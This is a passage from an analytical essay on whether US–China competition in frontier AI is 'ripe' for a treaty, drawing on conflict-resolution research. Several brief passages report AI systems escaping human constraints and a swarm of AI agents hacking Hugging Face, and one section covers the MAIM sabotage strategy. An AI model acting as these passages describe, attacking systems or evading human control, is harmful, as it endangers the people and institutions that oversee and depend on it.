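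Pechenkina and Thomas infer that the two sides see a stalemate differently. Rebels who keep fighting the army to a draw have shown that they can resist the state but not that they can defeat it, so compromise looks attractive to them. A government may tolerate the same draws because it is still in power, and it pays more attention when the rebels advance. This fits Druckman and Green's definition, in which rebel power is rising and government power is falling. Zartman could reply that a deadlock that hurts only the rebels is not mutually hurting. That would be fair, but then an observer can't infer ripeness from a deadlock alone.

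In *Words of War*, Eric Min (2025) analyses 92 wars between states fought from 1823 to 2003 and records for each day whether the opponents were negotiating. He identifies 189 periods of negotiation, of which 52 led to peace and 137 broke down. To measure how the fighting was going, he calculates how far the battles of the previous 60 days favoured one side. He then uses a statistical model to estimate how this imbalance affects the chance that talks will start and the chance that talks already under way will end the war.

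Min expects outside pressure to affect both, so he analyses the wars before and after 1945 separately. The United Nations and other institutions created after the Second World War made it much easier for third parties to push governments into talks.

| | Wars before 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war on which the opponents were negotiating | 11% | 28% |
| Negotiation periods that outsiders brought about | 23% | 67% |
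| Change in the likelihood of talks starting when the imbalance rises by one unit | +15% | +9% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in the likelihood of talks ending the war when the imbalance rises by one unit | +27% | About +120% |

The last figure is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about +20% to more than +300%. Even so, in both periods talks were more likely to end a war when one side had clearly been winning. This is a problem for ripeness theory, which suggests that serious negotiations should happen when neither side can win. Min measures what happened in battle, not what each side believed, and Zartman might say that a loser who makes concessions to cut its losses is surrendering, not looking for a joint solution. But if talks can succeed without a stalemate, Zartman is wrong to claim that a stalemate is necessary for success.

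Min also finds that, compared with a day without negotiations, a day of talks that the opponents began themselves raised the odds of the war ending by a factor of 11.8. A day of talks that outsiders pressed on them raised the odds by a factor of 2.8.

Min argues that outside pressure makes insincere talks more common. A government that proposes talks only to gain time risks looking weak, but it can agree to someone else's proposal without that risk. In one of his examples, the 1897 war between Greece and Turkey, there was little outside pressure, and the two sides did not negotiate until the Turks had shown their superiority on the battlefield. In another, the 1974 war over Cyprus, third parties kept the two sides talking almost constantly, but the talks achieved little until Turkey had made large territorial gains.

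Mediators may take on the most hopeless wars, which would make their efforts look less effective than they are. Min checks this using 151 diplomatic interventions in wars after 1945. Half of them came in the first third of the war, before anyone could know that it would drag on, and he finds no sign that mediators favoured wars with higher stakes or more participants. He does less to resolve a similar doubt about the factor of 11.8. Governments that start talks themselves may have already decided to stop fighting, in which case the talks are more a sign that the war is ending than a cause of it.

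The United States and China are not at war, so any lesson for AI rests on analogy. Outsiders prompted 59% of the negotiations in wars between minor powers but only 20% in wars involving a major power. Pressure from the UN may therefore do little to get the two countries to negotiate, and if it did, they might talk mainly for show. Min's results also suggest that a treaty could become easier if one country fell clearly behind and knew it. A mutual pause might prevent that by preserving any uncertainty about who was ahead.

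None of this shows that an agreement would last. *Moments of Opportunity* (Greig, 2001) studied mediation between enduring rivals, pairs of states with a long history of disputes. It found that the conditions that help mediators succeed in the short term differ significantly from those that improve the relationship over a longer period.

### Forecasting an AI treaty

Ripeness can still help a forecaster who uses it as evidence to update a probability. Suppose that, before looking for signs of ripeness, the forecaster puts the chance of a US–China treaty limiting frontier AI by a certain date at 5%. Suppose signs of ripeness appear in 90% of the cases that end in a treaty and in 40% of those that don't. These signs might include leaders on both sides saying that they cannot win the race, that it is harming them too much and that the other side would accept a deal. All three percentages are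 made up for illustration.

In 1,000 such cases, the numbers would be:

| | Treaty | No treaty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of ripeness | 45 | 380 | 425 |
| No signs | 5 | 570 | 575 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the first row, 45 of the 425 cases end in a treaty, so a forecaster who sees the signs should raise the estimate from 5% to 45/425, or about 11%. A forecaster who looks for the signs and doesn't find them should lower it from 5% to 5/575, or about 0.9%.

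Signs of ripeness roughly double the chance of a treaty, but most cases with these signs still end without one. The absence of signs has a larger effect, cutting the chance to less than a fifth of what it was. We would expect this pattern if ripeness were almost necessary for a treaty but far from sufficient. If ripeness were strictly necessary, as Zartman claims, and observers never missed it, the absence of signs would reduce the estimated chance to zero.

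The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 20% should move to 36% if they see the signs and to 4% if they do not.

Hindsight could distort the other two percentages. An analyst who knows that a conflict ended in a treaty will look harder for signs of ripeness and find more of them. Suppose the signs really appear in 70% of successful cases and 50% of the rest. Seeing them would then raise a 5% estimate only to about 7%, and not seeing them would lower it only to about 3%. The circularity that Kleiboer complained about would therefore make the signs less useful for forecasting. To avoid it, a forecaster should write down in advance what would count as a sign.

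The 40% is especially hard to estimate because it requires counting conflicts that looked ripe but didn't lead to negotiations. Zartman's ten comparison cases don't provide that count, since he chose conflicts that did lead to negotiations. He also limits the theory to the opening of talks, so a treaty forecast has to account separately for the chance that talks fail. In the wars Min studied, only 28% of negotiation periods led to peace, though a single war could have several such periods. The rate for an AI treaty might be higher or lower.

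Similar questions apply to any published forecast of an AI treaty, starting with what counts as a treaty. For example, the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but it doesn't limit how capable AI systems may become. A percentage alone also doesn't show whether the forecaster was considering ripeness, the success rate of past arms talks or something else. A forecast rests on ripeness only if the forecaster names the signs of ripeness and estimates how often they appear when no treaty follows.

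The calculation can't settle what a pause would do, because its percentages describe rivals who are still racing. If the race continues and neither government shows signs of wanting a way out, a forecaster has good reason to think a treaty unlikely. The same percentages may not apply when those signs disappear because the two countries have paused together.

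## Is the competition in frontier AI a stalemate that hurts both sides?

Zartman considers a conflict ripe for negotiation only if both parties believe they can't win by pressing on and both find the deadlock painful. Frontier AI in late 2026 meets these conditions only partly, at best. The United States is ahead, China is close enough to hope of catching up, and people on both sides still expect to benefit from the race. The officials and analysts who write about the race don't use Zartman's terms, so applying his definition to their evidence takes some judgement.

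### Can either side still expect to win?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the capability of American models, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

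Other estimates make the race look much closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. These percentages are compatible with a seven-month lag. When the best models all get most of a test right, their scores differ by only a few points, even if the follower needs months to gain those points.

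The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends heavily on the choice of test. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese commentary on AI and world order, noted that Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, came fourth out of 189 in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In late October the firm added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more private questions. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), thinks the new test is better because it is closer to the long, complex jobs people now give AI. That may be right, but part of the sudden widening comes from the change of test.

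A lead can also be large on one dangerous skill and still give little protection. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, compared Kimi K3 with the American models that are best at hacking:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
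| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best |
| Attacks that let the model run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker, but it completed the whole attack once, which only four publicly released models had done in earlier testing. A lead of some months doesn't achieve much for a government that wants to be the only one with a capability, unless the lead keeps growing.

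Whether it grows depends partly on how fast techniques spread. One way they spread is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to 祁. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind, and that China called the accusation "groundless". Prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on top of Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

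tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those it developed with its own chips, people and data and those it derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation. They don't know the proportions, and nobody outside the companies seems to. If the American share is large, China can stay close behind the United States without being able to pass it, while the United States can't shake China off. This would be the nearest thing in the race to a stalemate.

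Both governments are trying to break the stalemate, though. The United States is restricting chips, and its companies are making distillation harder. China is building substitutes. Within a year of the US tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. Muhammad Amir concludes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". 祁 thinks the controls still hurt, because companies now train AI agents by letting them attempt tasks repeatedly, which uses a lot of computing power. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap between American and Chinese models at up to nine months.

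Export controls give each side a reason to keep competing. American officials can argue that the controls are working and need tightening, while Chinese officials can point to progress despite them. In Zartman's terms, both sides are still escalating and neither has concluded that escalation is futile.

AI's growing role in AI research gives the leader another reason to hope. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because the company was using AI heavily in its own research, though other causes may have contributed. At that pace, a seven-month lead would represent as much progress as about 13 months did before (7 × 1.9 = 13.3). 祁 worries that better models will speed up the leader's research while Chinese companies lose access to those models' outputs. A fairly stable delay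 would then become a lasting difference in speed. There isn't yet enough evidence to say this has happened.

If the American lead did keep growing, it could make the competition either more or less ripe for negotiation. China might want to negotiate if it saw itself falling steadily further behind, but the United States would have less reason to if it expected to win outright. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a lead of about seven months and notes that what states want from such an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of the lead.

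Beijing could also decide that it is competing mainly in manufacturing. If it expects to win there, it isn't stuck, even if it is losing at chatbots. China already leads in AI publications and robots, by the AI Index's count, and 祁 expects Chinese factories to give the country an advantage in the data needed for robotics.

### Does the race hurt its participants or pay them?

Continuing a war usually harms both sides more than it benefits them, but AI has so far attracted a great deal of money. Caixin Global reported $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, out of total AI investment of $581.7 billion. Investors provide this money because they expect a return. A better model attracts more customers and helps its developer build the next one.

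Armed forces expect to gain as well. 周 cites foreign media reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Amir writes that states increasingly associate AI with "survival, influence, and military advantage". A government that thinks this way might endure considerable harm before it gave up the next generation of models, and the rival's progress would make it want those models more.

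The costs are large too. The American Stargate project plans to spend $500 billion on computing. The consultancy Gartner expected the world's data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, up from 447 the year before. But companies treat this spending as investment, and many suppliers and landowners profit from it. It would become painful in Zartman's sense if investors stopped expecting to get their money back. A crash could make that happen, but it would probably slow the race even without a treaty.

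Security incidents are more likely to cause the kind of pain that leads to talks. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* has described automated attacks in 2026 on water and electricity systems in several cities. Government restrictions have also hurt AI companies. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to Amir.

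Most of the harm these incidents did to people and companies didn't come from the other side. In Angola, Cuban and South African soldiers were killing each other, so ending the deadlock would end the losses. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company. After an incident like that, the US government could reasonably decide to supervise its own laboratories better and carry on racing. AI accidents would push the two countries towards a treaty only if leaders believed that the race itself causes the accidents, for example by making companies cut corners, and that domestic rules can't fix the problem while a rival keeps going.

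The chip controls are an exception, because the United States deliberately inflicts that harm on China. China bears most of the pain. Zartman's definition allows the pain to be unequal, but an American government that feels little of it has only a weak reason to settle.

The greatest possible harm is losing control of AI. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview in the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, cites a 20% chance of catastrophe. He attributes the figure to leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and points out that aviation and the nuclear industry accept only risks far below 1%. If both presidents believed the 20% figure, the race would look unbearable, but there is little sign that they do.

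### Do leaders think they are trapped?

Trump is openly enthusiastic about AI. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Xi told the same gathering that AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth". The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

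According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), both presidents recognise hazards, and fear of catastrophe helped put AI at the top of the agenda for their September summit. But a leader in a hurting stalemate would say, at least in private, that the contest was doing too much harm and that he saw no way to win it. Trump and Xi talk about AI as a valuable technology that needs some care. They may be more pessimistic in private, as Zartman's critics would point out, though their policies fit what they say in public.

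The most striking Chinese statement is a *Qiushi* article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

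The essay expresses a fear that resembles Zartman's precipice, but no sense of being stuck. 青原 recommends leaving industry reasonable room to experiment, drawing red lines for safety and beginning international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The essay blames poor relations partly on "certain countries" that keep imposing export controls and form exclusive clubs. A Chinese official who agreed with the essay would want Washington to change its behaviour but would see no need for China to give up its own programme.

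The essay does describe a problem that would make a treaty harder. International rules and standards often take years to negotiate, while the technology changes quickly, so governments are always behind. A pause would address this directly, but 青原 proposes better monitoring tools and flexible rules instead.

A way out is also hard to see. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset, its wish to widen the gap, as the main problem. Miailhe says that if one party refuses limits, others have little reason to slow down alone. Amir asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. On each of these accounts, both sides could dislike the race and still expect the other to reject a deal or cheat on it.

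The smaller agreements of 2026 need less trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident alert system would only require the two countries to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce the competition. In Pruitt's terms, the governments may be ready for this sort of contact but far from ready to bargain over frontier AI.

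### Are the companies more stuck than the governments?

The gap between the leading companies is smaller than the gap between China and the United States. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62, three points behind Claude Fable 5.2. No company can be confident of a lasting lead, but each can hope that its next model will take first place, and coming second may still be profitable.

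Their executives express something closer to a sense of being trapped. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown for the sake of safety. In the same essay, according to Lim and Kok, he warned that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, and not only for Americans. Someone who holds both views wants a slower race but is afraid of losing it. 祁 describes the same pressure from inside the industry and finds it hard to imagine a company leaving all its research to people if AI had doubled its rival's efficiency.

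This trap is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a hurting stalemate. It would become a game of chicken only if continuing were so bad that a company would rather stop alone. Amodei's remark about China suggests that he doesn't see it that way, and executives who think the technology is less dangerous have even less reason to.

Chinese companies seem to feel the danger less. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people, but not of AI that far surpasses them. If so, they may see recursive self-improvement as an ordinary engineering goal, while some of their American competitors see it as the start of a catastrophe.

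Companies could limit themselves before any treaty exists, and tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. But companies can't bind states, and Harjani noted that diplomacy so far has left out the private sector. American executives who feel trapped in the race help a treaty only if they persuade their government to seek one, and their warnings about China could instead lead the government to race harder.

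### Does the threat of sabotage already create a deadlock?

The race might be a stalemate even though leaders talk as if they could win. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

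Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would regard both as threats to their survival, so they wouldn't wait to see what happened. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. In their view, each state foresees this, so none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". They propose making it more stable by clarifying which acts would provoke which responses and by placing data centres away from cities.

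If they are right, the first part of Zartman's definition is already satisfied, since neither side can escalate to victory. Much depends on whether sabotage destroys a project or only delays it. Suppose that a government values a decisive lead at 100, the present situation at 30 and a failed bid at −20, and let *q* be the chance that sabotage succeeds. These numbers are made up for illustration. The value of a bid is then

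100(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 100 − 120*q*

This is below 30 only if *q* is more than about 58%, so the threat deters a bid if sabotage is likely enough to work. Now suppose that a sabotaged project can recover and that a delayed success is still worth 50. The value of a bid becomes

100(1 − *q*) + 50*q* = 100 − 50*q*

Even if sabotage is certain to succeed, a bid is worth 50, which is more than 30, so the threat of sabotage deters nobody. Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent. The United States and Israel used this computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it delayed the nuclear programme without ending it. AI software is easier to copy than a centrifuge, though the thousands of chips that run it are not.

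Sabotage also has to come at the right time. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and hard to observe. Intelligence services have missed large programmes before. The Soviet atomic bomb came sooner than the United States expected, and the West failed to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that rivals would need to draw the line early, well before AI begins to improve itself, because afterwards they might have too little time to act. An early line is safer but harder to justify, because it forbids work that is closer to ordinary research.

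A government might also doubt that its rival would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM can reply that covert attacks carry less risk and that a state may hesitate even if it isn't certain of being sabotaged. This reply seems plausible for an open bid for world domination, but less so for the steady commercial improvement both countries are pursuing now, where no single model is obviously worth an attack.

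Even a perfectly reliable threat of sabotage would produce a stalemate, but not necessarily one that hurts. If both sides held back for fear of sabotage but kept selling the models they already had, they could be fairly comfortable. Zartman would probably call that a soft stalemate. The parties would also have to believe they were in a stalemate, and the officials who talk about preserving America's lead evidently think a lead is worth having.

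### Do rare earths and chips fit the definition better?

A recent trade contest between the United States and China did hurt both sides quickly. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Tariffs climbed to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. In May, Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, on top of its existing controls on advanced chips.

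Talks in Geneva in May and London in June eased these measures, but both sides escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much wider controls. They covered some foreign products that contained as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, and they required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and the two sides suspended their newest measures for a year.

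The three weeks from China's announcement to the Busan meeting fall within the range of four days to six months that Zartman found between escalation and talks in his own cases. The standoff also fits his definition more closely than the AI race does:

| Part of the definition | Rare earths and chips, 2025 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can win by escalating | Each new restriction drew a damaging reply | The US hopes to widen its lead and China hopes to catch up |
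| The deadlock hurts both sides | Manufacturers ran short of parts within weeks | Most of the harm lies in the future, and investors still expect profits |
| Both see a way out | Each could suspend its measures and restore them if the other cheated | Neither can yet check reliably whether the other has stopped |

The case isn't conclusive. We don't know what the two presidents privately believed, and Trump may just have wanted a trade deal. Calling the standoff ripe because it ended in a truce would repeat the circular reasoning that Kleiboer criticised. But the plant closure and the repeated emergency talks before Busan are evidence of pain that a forecaster could have seen at the time.

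The result was a truce that left the dispute unsettled, as Zartman expects when only pain pushes the parties together. Each side has also been trying to become less vulnerable. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, America's main rare-earth miner, and China has kept investing in its own chips. If these efforts succeed, the next standoff will hurt less, and the two governments will have less reason to compromise.

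The truce has survived so far. The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it beyond its expiry in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), even though Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before they met. An arrangement can apparently prevent a trade war while the AI competition continues.

Chipmakers need rare earths, so China could in principle restrict rare earth exports to make the AI race itself more painful for the United States. This would bring the race closer to a mutually hurting stalemate, but any truce that followed might cover only the new restrictions. China would then have traded its leverage for chips or lower tariffs, and neither country would have agreed to limit its models.

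### How does the race differ from a war?

During a war, each failed offensive gives a government new evidence about its chances, and the casualties show what another year would be like. The worst harm from AI, by contrast, would come mostly at the end of the race. Someone who thinks AI is safe and someone who thinks it will become catastrophic past some threshold may both predict rising profits and only occasional accidents until then. Several good years therefore do little to show who is right, though they may well make the race feel safer.

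The event that convinces governments to negotiate may come too late. After a failed offensive the survivors can negotiate, but a loss of control over superintelligence might leave nobody able to. Zartman allows that a catastrophe the parties narrowly escape can have the same effect as one they foresee, so a serious but contained accident might lead governments to negotiate. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this. Lim and Kok write that such incidents made calls for independent safety evaluations and common standards more urgent. That September the two governments agreed on an alert channel, but they didn't agree to slow down.

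The competition in AI also has more than two parties. The idea of a bilateral stalemate depends on nobody else being able to overtake the two sides, but American companies compete with one another, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. Finke imagines a state outside an agreement among China and the NATO countries acquiring enough chips to match the largest training run the agreement permits. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that the signatories have time to build new data centres and stay ahead.

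More parties can make the race hurt more, since each has more rivals to fear, but they also make a way out harder to see. Washington and Beijing could both conclude that they were stuck and still refuse to stop because each was worried about a third country or a company that neither controlled.

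## Do ceasefires speed up or delay peace agreements?

A ceasefire, like an AI pause, stops a harmful activity before the parties have settled their dispute. Governments and armed groups have tried ceasefires thousands of times, so civil wars provide a lot of evidence on whether stopping early helps or hinders an agreement.

*Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) compares nine peace processes. It defines a ceasefire as any arrangement in which at least one party commits to stop the violence, temporarily or for good. The simplest kind, a cessation of hostilities, is only a promise to stop. A preliminary ceasefire adds monitoring or another way to check compliance. A definitive ceasefire, usually part of a peace agreement, also sets out how at least one side will disarm or join the national army.

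### How stopping early can delay a settlement

Opponents are often more willing to settle when a war is hurting them badly, so a truce can make them less willing to compromise. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a government and a rebel movement are dividing something worth 100. If the war goes on, the government expects to end up with 60 and the rebels expect 45. These add up to more than 100 because each side is slightly overconfident. Each will accept any deal worth at least the share it expects from fighting on, minus the losses it would suffer in the process.

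| | War continues | Truce |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each side of having no agreement | 15 | 2 |
| Least the government would accept | 60 − 15 = 45 | 60 − 2 = 58 |
| Least the rebels would accept | 45 − 15 = 30 | 45 − 2 = 43 |
| Total | 75 | 101 |

While the war continues, both sides would rather accept any deal that gives the rebels between 30 and 55 out of 100 than keep fighting. Under the truce, their minimum demands add up to 101, so no division satisfies both. Their combined demands rise because having no agreement is less harmful to them during a truce, not because either side has become more hostile or more ambitious.

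The truce also stops both sides from learning from battle. They can't agree partly because their expectations don't match, and fighting is one way to correct those expectations. A government that expects to get 60 might lower its estimate after a failed offensive, but during a truce it can go on believing that it would have won.

A truce tends to favour the government, which still runs the country while the rebels stop fighting and so give up what Zartman considers their only bargaining chip. The Salvadoran government wanted a ceasefire before political talks, but the FMLN refused because it believed that only military pressure had made the government negotiate. The two sides therefore fought through most of the UN mediation, until the FMLN stopped its attacks in November 1991, when a final deal was close.

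Either side may also use a truce to rearm, regroup or tighten its hold on territory. Peace Science Digest, which summarises academic research, adds that a truce can restore the morale of tired troops. If one side cheats and the truce collapses, the two sides may trust each other less than if they had never agreed to it.

The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in "Give War a Chance", a 1999 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that war can bring peace, either by exhausting everyone or by giving one side a decisive victory. In his view, outsiders who impose ceasefires prevent both, because the fighters recover and then go back to war. He thought that the Arab-Israeli war of 1948–49 might have ended within weeks if the UN Security Council had not ordered two ceasefires, and that imposed truces had prolonged the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

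Toft objects in *Ending Civil Wars* that Luttwak offers a few problematic historical cases but never defines "exhaustion". Without a definition, he could explain any war that resumes after a truce by saying the parties weren't yet exhausted, which is the same circularity Kleiboer found in ripeness theory. No one can observe how long the 1948 war would have lasted without the truces, and some wars go on for decades without reaching the natural end Luttwak has in mind. Even if he is right that decisive victories produce a more stable peace, that doesn't show that continued fighting leads to a negotiated agreement.

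### How a ceasefire can help the talks

A party that wants to settle has trouble proving it, because a party playing for time would say the same things. Keeping a ceasefire is more convincing than talk if it means passing up real chances to attack. But when a truce makes it easy to rearm, an insincere party will gladly sign too, so its opponent learns little from the signature.

A ceasefire also shows whether leaders control their fighters. There is little point in making concessions to a commander whose units will ignore the agreement. In February 2020 the Taliban called a short ceasefire, which many observers saw as a way to show that a fairly decentralised movement could carry out a deal. The United States signed an agreement with them at the end of that month. But leaders who control their fighters may still not want peace. The Taliban never settled with the Afghan government, and they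 captured Kabul in August 2021.

Working together on a ceasefire can also build trust. Officers from both sides may jointly investigate violations and set up lines of communication that are useful later. A lull makes life easier for civilians and keeps the front line from moving while negotiators discuss who should control which territory. It may also help leaders persuade their supporters to accept concessions, which is central to the most developed theory of how ceasefires affect ripeness.

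### Hurting and healing stalemates

In *Healing Stalemates*, Sticher (2022) accepts that ceasefires can remove the pressure to negotiate but argues that they can also help a conflict ripen. She distinguishes ripeness for negotiations, for concessions and for settlement, and thinks a ceasefire can help at each stage. Her doctoral thesis, *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (2021), helps explain what each stage requires. Leaders have a reason to negotiate once a settlement looks better than more war. They have a reason to make concessions once they stop expecting another offensive to improve their terms. To settle, they must also get their own people to accept the deal and trust each other to carry it out.

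In her view, Zartman's hurting stalemate can get leaders to start negotiating but may not be enough for them to reach an agreement. They usually also need a healing stalemate, in which violence has fallen far enough for trust and public support to grow.

Sticher's reason is that people at war dislike rewarding an enemy who has attacked them, so they may reject a deal that would leave them better off. Further fighting can teach leaders how strong the other side is, but it also deepens hatred of the enemy.

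In the example above, suppose continuing attacks make voters reject any deal that gives the rebels more than 25. The rebels want at least 30, so no agreement is possible, even though the leaders on both sides would prefer many possible deals to more war. Now suppose a ceasefire raises the voters' limit to 40 but lowers the cost of having no agreement only from 15 to 10, because both armies stay mobilised and expect to fight again if the talks fail. The rebels will accept 35 or more and the government will concede as much as 50, so any deal that gives the rebels between 35 and 40 is now possible. If the cost had fallen to 2, as in the table, no deal would be possible, however high the voters' limit.

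A ceasefire therefore has two opposite effects, and which one is larger depends partly on what the leaders want from it. Sticher's thesis describes three bargaining situations:

| What the leader wants | What a ceasefire is for | Likely form |
|---|---|---|
| To win the war ("Diminishing Opponent") | Resting, rearming or catching the enemy off guard | A promise without monitoring, which would make cheating harder |
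| Better terms ("Forcing Concessions") | Showing control over fighters and an interest in talks, while threatening to resume the war | A simple promise, often temporary |
| A deal ("Enabling Agreement") | Building trust and winning public support | A monitored ceasefire that both sides keep |

These situations depend on how each leader reads the conflict, so opponents can be in different ones at the same time. One side may be using a ceasefire to build trust while the other uses it to rearm and claims to be building trust too. Leaders can also return to an earlier situation, for example when a new foreign backer gives them hope of winning. The theory is therefore more realistic than a simple rule for or against ceasefires, but observers will find it as hard to apply as Zartman's.

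Sticher thinks a ceasefire that comes before leaders are ready to settle is more likely to help if it has a time limit. One plausible reason is that an approaching end date keeps up the threat of renewed war. Once a settlement is close, she prefers a ceasefire that is indefinite or tied to progress in the talks. She also warns against outside enforcement, because it keeps the parties from proving that they are holding their fire by choice, and she links externally enforced ceasefires to conflicts that stay unresolved for decades.

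### What 2,202 ceasefires can and cannot show

*Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) presents the first comprehensive dataset of ceasefires in civil wars. The dataset covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts and 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, ranging from one party's spoken promise to detailed written agreements among several parties.

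This comes to about 20 ceasefires per conflict. Only one ceasefire in each conflict can be the last, so about 95% were followed by another. A typical ceasefire therefore doesn't end a war, though it may still bring a settlement closer.

*Why conflict parties cease fighting*, a summary from the ETH Board, reports that the parties gave a peaceful resolution of the conflict as a main motive in nearly 70% of the ceasefires. It also reports that parties often use ceasefires for aims that are incompatible with peace, and a party with such aims would have good reason to hide them.

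It is much harder to tell from the data whether ceasefires cause peace agreements, because ceasefires don't happen at random. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues (2022) find in *Costs and Cover* that ceasefires are more likely when violence is intense, more civilians are suffering, the parties lack international support and a mediator is involved. Mediation gives leaders political cover to stop fighting, but it might also lead to an agreement on its own.

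Suppose that ceasefires have no effect at all on peace agreements. An agreement follows within a year in 20% of conflicts with a mediator and 5% of those without. Mediators are at work in 80% of the conflicts that have a ceasefire and 30% of those that don't. All these percentages are invented. The share of conflicts that reach an agreement would be:

- with a ceasefire: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
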